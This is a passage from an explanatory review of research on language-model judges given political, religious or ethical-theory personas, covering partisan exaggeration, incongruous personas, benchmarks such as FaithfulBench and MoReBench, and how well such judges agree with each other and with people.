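The study has no ratings from real partisans, so it can't show whether these judges are faithful. Some of the defensiveness may match how partisans judge, since people may well be quicker to see hatred in an attack on their own group. The researchers also told the judge to reflect the persona's likely "biases", so a one-sided verdict is partly what they asked for.

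Llama 70B flagged attacks on Republicans 12.5 points more often as a right persona than as a left one. A direct test of whether this gap is realistic would have Democrats and Republicans rate the same posts. If the real gap were 5 points, the model's would be 2.5 times too large, and if it were 25 points, the model's would be half the size it should be.

Even then, the comparison would be complicated because the researchers deliberately picked extreme personas. A judge that imitated them perfectly could still exaggerate the views of ordinary voters. The researchers also didn't publish rates for how the models judged the political posts without a persona, so it isn't clear whether the left personas, the right ones or both moved away from the models' defaults.

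A developer may not want a judge that imitates partisans faithfully. If real partisans excuse attacks on their opponents, such a judge would be a poor moderator for a platform that both sides use. It could still be useful for predicting which posts each side will report.

### Exaggerated party positions

For opinions, models can be compared with real partisans. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from a long-running survey of American voters. One uses a scale from 1 (the government should insure everyone's medical costs) to 7 (people should rely on private insurance). Respondents gave their own position and said where they thought each party stood. Six models then placed the parties.

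The models put the parties further apart than Democrats and Republicans put themselves, and further apart than the human respondents guessed. The researchers describe this with a formula that can be written as:

predicted Republican position = R + γ(R − D)

R and D are the average positions that Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves, and γ (gamma) is the amount of exaggeration. An accurate prediction has a γ of 0. Suppose that Republicans average 4.5 on a question and Democrats 3.5. The human respondents' average γ was 0.44, which would give a predicted Republican average of 4.94. GPT-4's γ was 0.89, which gives 5.39. GPT-3.5 and Gemini both had a γ of 1.66, which gives 6.16. Llama 3 8B had the lowest γ of the six models, at 0.59.

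These averages are imprecise because γ varied a lot between questions. Like the exaggeration ratio, γ is unreliable when the two groups hardly differ.

The questions also differ slightly, because people placed themselves while the models placed "the Republican Party", whose platform may be more extreme than its voters. That could explain some of the exaggeration, but not why the models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question. The result fits Bang, Kim and Min's finding that simulated Democrats and Republicans were too far apart. On a questionnaire about moral values, though, five of the six models had a lower γ than on the voter survey, and Llama 3 8B's was negative, which means the model understated the difference.

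Jeoung and colleagues trace the exaggeration to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to overrate whatever distinguishes a group from others. Only about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, but the association is strong because red hair is even rarer elsewhere. Similarly, a model may give too much weight to the answers that most clearly separate Republicans from Democrats, even if few Republicans give them.

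The researchers tried warning models about this heuristic, asking for reasons, and asking for a revised answer after an explanation. On the voter survey, each method made the four models that relied most on a party's most distinctive answers rely on them less. GPT-4's score on this measure fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 in the real survey data. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4's estimates of the parties' average positions also became more accurate.

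None of this tests how a model rates responses, but the same error could easily affect a judge. A judge told to rate health policy advice as a Republican might prefer an answer that calls for ending public insurance to a more moderate one that most Republicans would like better.

### People who disagree with their own side

Exaggeration is a particular problem for people with mixed views, who are common. According to Liu and colleagues, 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The researchers call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a liberal who wants more military spending.

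Their experiment tests writing. Seven models wrote short statements from the point of view of various personas, and GPT-4 decided which of two opposing positions each statement supported. GPT-4 didn't have to adopt a standpoint itself, and its labels closely matched those of human raters. The table shows how often the statements supported the position in the prompt on political issues:

| Persona | Seven-model average | GPT-3.5 |
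|---|---|---|
| Position only | 91.6% | 100% |
| Position with a matching political label | 92.5% | 100% |
| Position with a conflicting political label | 75.9% | 83.5% |

A matching label made little difference, while a conflicting one lowered the success rate by about 16 points. The models sometimes wrote in favour of the position usually associated with the label, although the prompt had stated the opposite. The effect was smaller for race and gender, where the success rate was about 8 and 5 points lower with conflicting labels than with matching ones.

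Training on human preferences seems to have helped. The Llama models with this training succeeded in 90.3 percent of cases, compared with 81.1 percent for related models trained only on example answers. The gains were larger for positions associated with liberals and women. The two groups of models also learned from different data, so the type of training may not be the only cause.

A judge given an incongruous persona could fail in the same way. For example, a developer might ask it to rate two answers about abortion for a conservative who supports legal abortion. A judge that relies on the label "conservative" will choose the anti-abortion answer, even though the prompt states the person's view. In EVALUESTEER, GPT-4.1-Mini similarly inferred a user's position on abortion from the user's other traditional views.

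If the developer already knows the person's view on an issue, it may be better to leave out the party label. The label is more useful when the person's view is unknown, although the judge will then be guessing from what is typical of the party.

### First-person and third-person instructions

A developer can tell a judge that it is a conservative or ask it to predict what a conservative would prefer. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how this choice of wording affects the opinions models express, using moral profiles instead of party labels. They gave 12 models moral questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected a value, such as respect for authority, and then had the models take the Political Compass Test.

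In the first-person version, the prompt presented the moral answers as the model's own. In the third-person version, the prompt attributed them to someone else, and the model predicted that person's political answers. Another version gave the model the role of a political strategist choosing the political answers most likely to attract a voter with those moral views.

The researchers measured the distance each model moved on the political map, whose axes run from −10 to 10, when it went from rejecting a value to endorsing it. The average distance over seven values was 6.1 points in the first person, 6.7 in the third person and 8.5 for the strategist. The third-person distance was larger than the first-person distance for six of the seven values, though only negligibly for fairness.

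GPT-4o also rated how well the models' stated reasons fitted the moral profile, and it rated the third-person reasons higher for five of the seven values. Yuan and colleagues suggest that first-person wording may let the model's own values influence its responses. If so, third-person wording would reduce default drift, but the larger movement could also be caricature.

The study has some human data that help to tell these apart. The researchers gave 100 people the same political test and questions about two ethical theories: utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. For each theory, they compared 30 people who mostly endorsed it with 30 who mostly didn't. These are the distances between the two groups' average positions, and between the models' average positions under the two profiles:

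| Theory | People | First person | Third person | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Deontology | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

For utilitarianism, the models moved about 1.5 times as far as people did with first-person wording and twice as far with third-person wording. For deontology, they moved slightly less than people did with either wording, but third-person wording brought them closer to the human distance. So third-person wording isn't always more faithful, and it may make an existing exaggeration worse.

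The human groups don't exactly match the profiles given to the models. The endorsing group included anyone who endorsed the theory more often than not, while the profiles described someone who endorsed it consistently. A consistent utilitarian might well differ more from other people than a typical member of that group does, so some of the models' extra movement may be justified.

The results from the strategist prompt suggest that developers should be careful with instructions such as "choose the response that will appeal most to conservatives". A judge given this instruction has to decide what would win conservatives over, which may be more extreme than what they believe. The strategist prompt also produced the most "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers.

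### What changes inside the model

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, examined what happens inside a language model when it adopts a political viewpoint. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Some directions in this space correspond to contrasts in meaning, such as good versus bad. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words fell along the good–bad and liberal–conservative directions.

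Without a persona, words' positions on the liberal-conservative and good-bad directions were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. With a liberal or conservative persona, words nearer that persona's end of the political direction were also nearer the good end, with correlations of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one. The two personas also differed in how they related other ideas, such as strength, masculinity and individualism, to good and bad. Seven other models showed similar differences.

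To test whether these changes affect the model's answers, the researchers pushed its internal state along one direction, such as soft–hard, while it classified words on another, such as good–bad. The differences in effect between the two personas largely matched those predicted from the new relations (correlation 0.69). A political persona therefore seems to change how a model connects ideas, as well as which side it takes.

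The differences between personas also correlated with differences in word associations between liberal and conservative texts, at 0.64 on average. This suggests that the models have learned something about how partisans use language. But the texts were news articles, political podcasts and campaign emails, whose writers and speakers are often more partisan than ordinary voters. If models learn about Republicans and Democrats mainly from such material, that could help explain why they place the parties too far apart.

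Kozlowski and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read from the model's internal state whether it represented a claim as true or an action as acceptable. On uncontroversial examples, the classifiers mostly stayed accurate whichever persona the model had. On controversial actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the classifiers' median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent with the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 percent with the conservative one.

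A faithful judge should show roughly this pattern, changing its verdicts on contested questions and keeping them the same on the rest. However, another language model, GPT-5-mini, decided which actions each side would endorse, so the result may partly reflect stereotypes that the two models share. Llama also rarely denied climate change, even as a conservative. This could be default drift, although many conservatives don't deny it either.

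The researchers collected Llama's answers to the controversial statements in two formats. In the open format, they asked Llama whether a claim was true, or told it they wanted to do something, and let it reply freely. Another model then labelled each reply as accepting, ambivalent or rejecting. In the yes/no format, Llama had to say whether the claim was true or the action was wrong.

The same persona can give different impressions in the open and yes/no formats. An open reply can show ambivalence that a yes or no would hide. For actions, the open format also counted practical help as acceptance and a refusal as rejection. A model that declined to help someone buy a gun would therefore seem to disapprove, even if it would answer "no" when asked whether buying one is wrong. Having a judge pick one of two responses is closer to the yes/no format, so a persona that seems convincing in conversation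 still needs to be tested on ratings.

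## Judges applying a religious tradition

Many religions have scriptures, catechisms or legal codes that believers treat as binding, whereas no document settles what a conservative must believe. A researcher can give a judge the tradition's teaching on the question, or can give it a religious role and rely on its training. Skytland and colleagues gave their judges a role and a general rubric, while Kadous and colleagues wrote separate guidance for every case in *FaithfulBench*.

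Both groups wanted to know how well AI assistants advise believers, so most of their published results are about the assistants. Those results depend on the judges applying the tradition faithfully, which neither group tested directly.

### A judge in the role of a Christian expert

The Christian benchmark has 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. About 43 percent have a factual answer key. For the rest, Skytland and colleagues told a language model to act as a Christian expert in the relevant area and score how well each answer fits a Christian view of the issue. An answer can also earn credit in other areas, as when advice about money brings in faith or character. The researchers define Christianity by the Nicene Creed, a statement of belief shared by Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches.

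The 20 models averaged 78 under the general rubric and 61 under the Christian one, and the largest fall was 31 points on faith. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models avoid theological commitments and fall back on personal autonomy and therapeutic language. The questions and the scoring method stayed the same, so the judges' new role and rubric changed the ratings. They also changed the order of the models, which should have stayed much the same if the judges had simply become stricter. Grok 4 fell from a tie for first under the general rubric, with 85, to a tie for eighth under the Christian one, with 63. Qwen3 235B fell only from 83 to 70 and came first under the Christian rubric.

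The judges therefore applied different criteria, but these could still be a caricature of what Christians want. Scores on money fell by 16 points, and the researchers note that the models gave competent budgeting advice but rarely mentioned stewardship, generosity or trust in God. Many Christians might be content with that advice. For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,125 Americans on whether they expected religion to come up in answers to 343 everyday questions. A similar survey of Christians would show whether a Christian judge looks for religion more often than Christians do.

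Skytland and colleagues had human experts in theology, psychology and ethics review the benchmark's questions, but not the judges' verdicts. To check the judges, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o score the same subset of questions. The two ranked the assistants similarly and both showed the fall in scores on faith, although the paper gives no correlation. Small changes to the judges' prompt also had little effect on the rankings. These checks show that the ratings are fairly consistent, but not that they are faithful, especially as both judges come from OpenAI and may represent a Christian expert in the same way. The researchers leave comparison with pastors, theologians and lay Christians to future work.

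### Christian reasoning or religious vocabulary

In the benchmark's example about forgiving a friend, the low-scoring answer recommends forgiveness for the user's own healing, while the high-scoring one grounds it in God's forgiveness of us. Only the high-scoring answer mentions God, Scripture, prayer or a pastor, so a judge that counted religious words would rank the two answers the same way as a judge that correctly assessed the theology.

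The published evaluation of the low-scoring answer makes a theological criticism, that the answer's reasoning is self-interested. It also criticizes the answer for not mentioning Scripture or reconciliation. But the rubric treats Scripture as an extra sign of alignment, not a requirement, and the answer does mention reconciliation, saying that forgiveness doesn't require reconciliation when it isn't safe. A second example, about finding purpose after a successful career, has the same weakness. The low-scoring answer suggests mentoring, self-reflection and therapy, while the high-scoring one quotes Augustine and recommends prayer and Scripture.

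A better test would vary the reasoning and the vocabulary separately, with answers like these:

| | Christian reasoning | Therapeutic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Religious words** | God has forgiven you, so forgive your friend, and pray for the strength to do it. | Pray and read a psalm each night, because it will help you feel better. |
| **Plain words** | You have been forgiven for worse, so you owe your friend the same, even if it brings you no relief. | Let go of your resentment for your own sake, perhaps with a therapist's help. |

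The informative test is whether a judge prefers a plainly worded answer with Christian reasoning or a religious-sounding answer with therapeutic reasoning. A faithful judge should prefer the plain answer, while a judge that rewards religious vocabulary will prefer the other. Skytland and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Looking for religious words is the right method for some purposes. To test whether assistants bring up religion at all, Wingate and colleagues told their judge to give the top score whenever an answer mentioned a faith, a practice such as prayer, or a figure such as a rabbi or imam. Even an answer that advised a user to stop praying would get the top score. Such a judge is useful for measuring how often assistants leave religion out, but it is unsuitable for training an assistant for believers.

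Kadous and Olsen (2026) provide better evidence that judges can look past vocabulary in *JaleesBench*, whose 140 scenarios on Sunni Islam later became part of *FaithfulBench*. They gave two judges the relevant texts for each scenario and counted citations separately from the scores. In scenarios that hinge on an Islamic practice or ruling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited the Quran or a hadith (a report of what the Prophet said or did) in 20 percent of its first answers, and Qwen3-235B did so in 49 percent. Across all scenarios, the judges gave Sonnet an average of +0.23 and Qwen −0.48, on a scale from −1 to +1. The comparison is rough because these scores come from later in the conversation, after the user has pushed back, but it suggests that citing scripture isn't enough to earn a high score.

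In one scenario, a user wants to reconcile two estranged siblings by falsely telling each that the other said affectionate things. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, cited a genuine teaching that permits a well-meant falsehood to make peace, and wrote the messages. The judges gave it the lowest score despite the citation, and whether they were right is debatable. Kadous and Olsen think Ansari misapplied the teaching, but a reader could reply that making peace is exactly what the user was trying to do. No scholars had formally reviewed the scenarios or the verdicts when the paper appeared.

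### Guidance for each case

Kadous and colleagues extended this method to eight sets of scenarios, seven religious and one based on secular philosophy. They tested five assistants, which were told nothing about the user's religion, told it in one line, or given a one-page guide to advising within the tradition. The user pushed back after the first answer. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the first answer and then the whole conversation. The judges were not shown what the assistant had been told.

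In the Catholic scenario about assisted dying for the user's father, the judge's guidance describes the choice between cruelty and compassion as a false one, because hospice and palliative care are the compassionate option. A good answer must help the user practically and spiritually. An answer that endorses an assisted death or helps to arrange one scores −1.

GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told that the user was a practising Catholic, answered that the Church could not approve of assisted dying, but that refusing it did not mean letting the father suffer. The answer advised the user to consider what the father wanted and to call a priest. Gemini scored it +1 for rejecting both euthanasia and the false choice between euthanasia and suffering.

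The user then asked Terra to set faith aside and say what the sensible decision would be. Terra went through a checklist about the father's mental capacity and possible coercion, and concluded that if he met these conditions, his choice would carry great weight in secular ethics. Gemini scored the whole conversation −1, on the grounds that Terra had contradicted its earlier advice and validated an act that the Church considers intrinsically evil. The benchmark's results average the two judges' scores, but the paper doesn't give Opus's scores for this conversation.

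The +1 follows almost directly from the guidance, but the −1 takes more interpretation. Terra described what secular ethics implies, at the user's request, and a Catholic reviewer might or might not consider that an endorsement. Even with detailed guidance, the judge still has to decide whether an answer endorses a view or only describes it.

This is still much easier than playing a Christian expert, because the guidance states what the tradition teaches and which mistakes matter most. The difference is similar to that between naming a country and stating its norm in the etiquette tests. Doing well on *FaithfulBench* shows that a judge can apply a religious standard, but not that it would know the standard without help.

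Some of the published verdicts probably go against the judges' defaults. In one case, a woman whose mother died 14 months earlier asked for a budget that covers weekly sessions with a medium. Qwen3-235B replied warmly and gave her a budget with $600 for the sessions. Judges usually reward kind replies that do what the user asked, but the Catechism rejects consulting mediums, and both judges gave this reply −1. Kadous and colleagues don't report how the judges score without the guidance, so it isn't clear how many verdicts the guidance changed.

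Comparisons between traditions also depend on the judges' guidance. When the assistants didn't know the user's religion, they averaged −0.05 on Sunni scenarios and +0.49 on Buddhist ones. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the assistants' therapeutic defaults, which conflict with binding religious rules. Sunni scores remained lower than most others when the assistants had the one-page guide, and the researchers acknowledge that the judges' guidance for Sunni Islam may simply be stricter.

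### Agreement between the judges

Across 99,898 pairs of scores, Gemini and Opus agreed exactly 75 percent of the time and came within half a point of each other 94 percent of the time. The results varied with what the assistant knew:

| Information given to the assistant | Correlation between judges | Scores within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's religion | 0.85 | 91.7% |
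| The religion, in one line | 0.82 | 94.6% |
| A one-page guide | 0.68 | 95.4% |

The correlation falls in the last row because most answers written with the guide scored near the top of the scale. When scores hardly vary, even small disagreements lower the correlation. The clustering also makes chance agreement more likely. If each judge gave +1 to a random 80 percent of answers, they would still agree at least 64 percent of the time.

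Complete reversals were uncommon. When the assistant knew the user's religion, Gemini gave a +1 and Opus a −1 in 1.4 percent of the pairs (about 930). Rerunning the same judge changed the sign of a score about 3 percent of the time.

Gemini was also one of the five assistants. With no information about the user's religion, it gave its own answers an average score of 0.119, while Opus gave them 0.087. Kadous and colleagues describe this as a small amount of self-favour. But Gemini also scored Inkling, a model from another company, 0.04 higher than Opus did, which is a slightly larger gap, so Gemini may be a more lenient judge overall.

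The judges in *JaleesBench* agreed less. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score 66 percent of the time and differed by at least one point in about 15 percent of cases. Opus was more generous by an average of 0.22 points, whereas in *FaithfulBench* it was slightly stricter. An assistant's absolute score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

High agreement shows that the guidance is clear enough for models from two companies to interpret it in much the same way, but not that their interpretation is right. If the guidance misstates a teaching, two judges that follow it will agree on the wrong score. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that two judges don't amount to ground truth and that no human raters scored the conversations.

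### What the expert reviewers checked

The expert audits of the Sunni, Jewish and Catholic sets come closest to a human check. One reviewer for each tradition read its one-page guide and ten of its scenarios. The reviewers could approve or flag each scenario, the user's pushback, the guidance for the judge, and the verdicts the judges had given on real conversations.

Reviewing a judge's verdicts is the right kind of check, but the paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with them. The 30 scenarios are about 11 percent of the 264 in these three sets. Reviewers who can see a judge's score and reasons may also be more likely to accept the score than if they had first scored the conversation themselves. All three reviewers co-wrote the paper, and Kadous and colleagues call it an audit by the team, not an independent review.

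The Jewish audit led to corrections in the guide and in the judges' guidance for four scenarios. If all four were among the ten that the reviewer sampled, the 38 unsampled scenarios could contain many similar errors. After the corrections, the average scores changed by less than they do between runs of the same judge. That is reassuring about the averages, but correcting four of 48 scenarios can't move an average far. It would be more useful to know whether the verdicts on those four changed.

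Reviews of the other five sets were unfinished when the paper appeared. One person, a Byzantine-rite Catholic who has studied Buddhist and Taoist sources, is to review the Buddhist, Taoist, Eastern Christian and secular sets. A practising Buddhist might raise different objections to the Buddhist set than this reviewer would.

### Comparisons with human raters

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, compared judges with people on questions of Islamic law. They took rulings from an established encyclopedia and wrote 120 questions in Arabic and English, each with a reference answer for each of the four main Sunni schools of law. The judge saw an assistant's answer beside the reference answer and rated how closely they matched. Two people per language checked 48 answers each. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

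| Raters compared | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and people | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Atif and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their judge because of these results. In Arabic, it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Claude 3.5 Haiku was only slightly worse than GPT-4o in English but much worse in Arabic, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed the problem. *FaithfulBench* is entirely in English. Both models are old, and newer ones may not show such a gap.

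The judge's task was to compare an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Its prompt didn't mention Islam, and someone who knew nothing about Islamic law could have done the task. Good agreement here is evidence that a judge can use a religious answer key, but it doesn't show that the judge could decide which of two pieces of advice a Muslim should prefer.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar check, in which a judge and human annotators agreed on 79 percent of 200 items in Arabic and English. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.51). In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, one person reviewed the judge's evaluations of Islamic essays and saw no need for changes. Such a review could reveal an obvious failure, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

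Other researchers have compared judges only with other language models. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), researchers tested six possible judges for rating advice about changing religion and chose GPT-5.4 because its ratings were closest to the others' consensus. This method guards against choosing a judge with unusual ratings, but if all six models lean the same way, the chosen judge will share that bias.

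Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, had three judges score Christian pastoral advice and compared their scores with those GPT-5.4 gave as a Southern Baptist pastor, a Catholic theologian, an Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor and a Pentecostal chaplain. The judges gave higher scores than this simulated panel in 92.3 percent of 1,680 comparisons, by about 9 points out of 100 on average. Chao treats the judges' scores as likely upper bounds on what human reviewers would give. The gap could also have arisen because GPT-5.4 exaggerated how strict denominational clergy are, and without human scores there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

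The five imitation reviewers agreed very closely on theological and pastoral quality (alpha = 0.88), which Chao takes as strong agreement across traditions. Some of this agreement may be real, since clergy from all five churches would condemn advice that denied the resurrection or ignored a threat of suicide. But the scenarios also cover baptism and the Eucharist, on which these churches disagree, and the one model that played all five reviewers may have given much the same ratings in each role. Chao plans to recruit three to five ministers, theologians or chaplains, whose ratings would be the first real validation of these judges.

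### Who can say what a tradition holds

Recruiting human reviewers raises the question of whose judgment should count, and the answer differs between religions. The Catholic Church has a central authority, and a pope issued the Catechism as a sure norm for teaching the faith. There are good grounds for saying that a judge that follows it applies Catholic teaching, even if individual Catholics disagree with it. Taoism has a central text but nobody with the authority to settle its meaning. For Judaism, Kadous and colleagues chose an eighteenth-century work on ethics as their main source, because they thought that no legal code could be used to reach accurate verdicts without its commentaries and later rulings. Their guidance leaves real disputes to the user's own rabbi.

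In Islam, many authorities hold that only qualified human scholars may issue religious rulings. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy requires such scholars to vet AI output on religious matters. It also reports that Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot gives only rulings scholars have already approved and passes other questions to a scholar. On this view, a language-model judge may compare an answer with an existing ruling but shouldn't work out a new one. But a judge that scores millions of answers for training will constantly encounter cases no scholar has ruled on.

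Scholars also disagree with each other. Atif and colleagues include a question about whether Islam prescribes a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Maliki and Hanafi schools say it doesn't, and the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools say it does. If a developer asks a judge to choose between these two answers on behalf of "a Sunni Muslim", neither is correct for all four schools. The developer needs to name the school or leave such pairs out of the training data.

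Kadous and colleagues first wrote 100 scenarios for six Protestant denominational families and gave the assistants a single guide for all of them. Average scores with the guide ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that the scores measured which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped the scenarios.

They replaced it with the set of advice that seven Protestant traditions share. Sixteen percent of the 50 questions they tried produced substantive differences, mainly about the use of force, oaths, money, and rules for the household, the body and the calendar. But models from a single family wrote and compared all seven traditions' answers, so a tendency to smooth over differences could have made the traditions look more alike than they are.

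Even sorting disagreements by importance can favour one tradition. Chao divides doctrine into core beliefs, serious differences between churches, and matters of individual freedom. The scheme comes from Protestant teaching and places the sacraments and ordination in the middle group, whereas Catholics and Orthodox Christians regard both as essential to the Church. Chao therefore adjusts the rubric for questions asked from a Catholic or Orthodox standpoint, so that a judge should mark down an answer that treats defined Catholic dogma as private opinion. The human panel has not yet tested whether the judges do this as a Catholic or Orthodox reviewer would.

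## Judges told to follow one ethical theory

A developer who asks a judge to apply an ethical theory has less trouble deciding whose version counts than one who asks it to rate as a Catholic. The theory's premises fit in a paragraph, and anyone can apply them. Sometimes they imply a verdict, and a researcher can then check the judge against it without recruiting a panel of believers. A theory also aims to be a single coherent view, whereas the principles in a constitution may conflict.

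Philosophers usually distinguish three families of ethical theory. Consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Deontology holds that duties and rules determine whether an act is right. Virtue ethics holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do.

Some ethical theories settle a verdict more firmly than others. In one scenario from *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), a hospital director can fund either palliative care for 10 dying children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. A utilitarian would almost certainly fund the clinic. A virtue ethicist could defend either choice, because compassion favours the children and practical wisdom may favour the clinic. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts the "rigid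 algorithms" of the other two theories with virtue ethics' sensitivity to the details of each case. Utilitarianism should therefore give a clearer test of a judge than virtue ethics does.

In most of the experiments, models resolve dilemmas rather than rate other models' answers. These experiments test whether a model can work out what a theory implies, which a faithful judge also has to do.

### Ethical policies in the prompt

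Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) argued in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* that developers should build models that can reason from whatever ethical policy the prompt contains, rather than train one set of values into them. A policy, in their sense, ranks some moral values above others.

"Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment" tested five OpenAI models on four dilemmas. Heinz must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug for his dying wife. Monica must decide whether to give first authorship of a paper to a sick friend who did less of the work. Timmy must choose between fixing a security bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding. The models had the most trouble with the fourth dilemma, Rajesh's.

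For each dilemma, the researchers wrote policies under all three theories at three levels of abstraction. Timmy's virtue-ethics policies amount to these:

| Level | Policy |
|---|---|
| 2 (values only) | Friendship matters more than responsibility. |
| 1 (values and where they apply) | Loyalty in personal relationships matters more than professional responsibility. |
| 0 (this case) | Timmy's loyalty to his loved ones matters more than his responsibility to customers. |

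Every policy had an opposite that reversed both the ranking and the correct verdict. That made 18 policies per dilemma and 72 in all. Each model received every policy six times, with the answer options in different orders. A model that gave its default verdict regardless of the policy would score 50 percent.

| Model | Virtue ethics | Consequentialism | Deontology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
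| GPT-3 | 52% | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| text-davinci-002 | 78% | 72% | 84% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84% | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 63% | 59% | 83% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 94% | 100% | 93% |

GPT-3 almost never departed from its default. ChatGPT did worse than text-davinci-003, and Rao and colleagues suggest that aggressive alignment training makes a model rigid. Their results only partly support this, because text-davinci-003, which had also learned from human preferences, beat text-davinci-002, which had not.

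Each theory has policies that favor opposite sides, so a correct answer shows that a model followed a ranking of two values, not that it derived a verdict from the theory. Some of the theory labels are also questionable. One of Monica's "consequentialist" policies is that people should benefit in proportion to their work, a principle of desert that many consequentialists would reject. The gaps between the columns may therefore reflect how plainly the researchers worded each policy.

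Five human annotators also had trouble matching the answer key. Each matched it on 45 to 51 of the 72 policies, and their majority verdict matched it on 58. The researchers take this as a sign that the task is complex, but it could equally mean that some of the key's verdicts don't follow from the policies.

### Rajesh's dilemma

GPT-4 made no mistakes on the first three dilemmas. All 29 of its errors, out of 432 answers, concerned Rajesh, a teacher who has taken a job in a small town in northern India. He eats meat, but the families near the school are strict vegetarians for religious reasons. The dilemma is whether he should accept a landlord's offer to rent him a house if he eats meat only in secret and never tells the neighbours.

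| Policy level | Virtue ethics | Consequentialism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (this case) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (most abstract) | 25% | 33% | 100% |

GPT-4 always advised Rajesh to accept when it was given no policy. It gave the same advice when the policy put compassion for the neighbours' beliefs above justice, arguing that he could keep his diet while respecting those beliefs. Rao and colleagues call this a gap in cultural understanding. They point out that this is the only dilemma that sets a community's values against an individual's. They also note that the models favour secular and self-expression values by default, as EVALUESTEER's judges later did.

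The deontology column complicates that explanation. One of those policies requires Rajesh to put the community's religious beliefs and practices above his own needs, and every time, GPT-4 correctly told him to refuse. It could side with the community when the policy plainly required it, but failed when it had to work out what compassion required. A secret meal may look compassionate to anyone who thinks the neighbours would be hurt only if they found out. If GPT-4 reasoned this way, its default values affected how it interpreted the principle, even though it was willing to follow it. This kind of default drift is hard to spot because the model appears to be reasoning from the assigned value.

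The low consequentialist score at Level 2 may instead be due to errors in the answer key. One of those policies is to maximise everyone's benefits equally, and the answer in the key is that Rajesh should therefore refuse. But accepting suits both Rajesh and the landlord, and arguably harms the neighbours only if they find out. The key is also somewhat suspect because the two text-davinci models scored 8 percent on these policies, far below the 50 percent they would have got by repeating one verdict.

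### Reasoning under a named theory

In one part of *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral reasoning, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) name an ethical theory in the prompt, define it in a paragraph and ask the model for its reasoning and a decision. This part has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. Three are Kant's deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics. The other two base morality on agreement. Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under Gauthier's contractarianism, an act is right if it follows rules that rational, self-interested bargainers would accept.

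The benchmark grades the reasoning more than the verdict. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 yes-or-no criteria and weighted them by importance, and a language model checked whether each answer met them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 14 models averaged 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. Scores varied much more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, for example, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9.

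Chiu and colleagues conclude that models favor Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, perhaps because academic writing covers these theories most or because of how developers train models on preferences. But each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so the virtue-ethics criteria may have been harder to meet. Gemini's score is also doubtful because the main results grade the thinking a model produces before its answer. For closed models, this is usually only a summary, which may omit some of the model's reasoning.

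Even so, the averages are well below the 93 percent that GPT-4 scored two years earlier when choosing verdicts. The two scales aren't equivalent, but a model can reach the right verdict without making most of the points a philosopher would expect in its defense. The averages come from 2025 models, and current ones may well do better.

### The same dilemma in different words

A faithful judge should apply a theory the same way when only the wording changes. Nokhiz and colleagues gave three small open models four scenarios, with three wordings meant to invite each kind of reasoning. Gemini-driven agents and human annotators translated the 108 answers into formal logic. The researchers then checked each pair of answers to the three wordings for contradictions.

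The paper reports contradictions in 25 percent of pairs for deontology, 22 percent for utilitarianism and about 14 percent for virtue ethics, but its results for individual models average 19 percent for utilitarianism and 8 percent for virtue ethics. Its headline figure of 78 percent comes from a single scenario under deontology, where seven of the nine pairs were contradictory. In that scenario, someone comforts a mother with dementia by lying about her husband's death.

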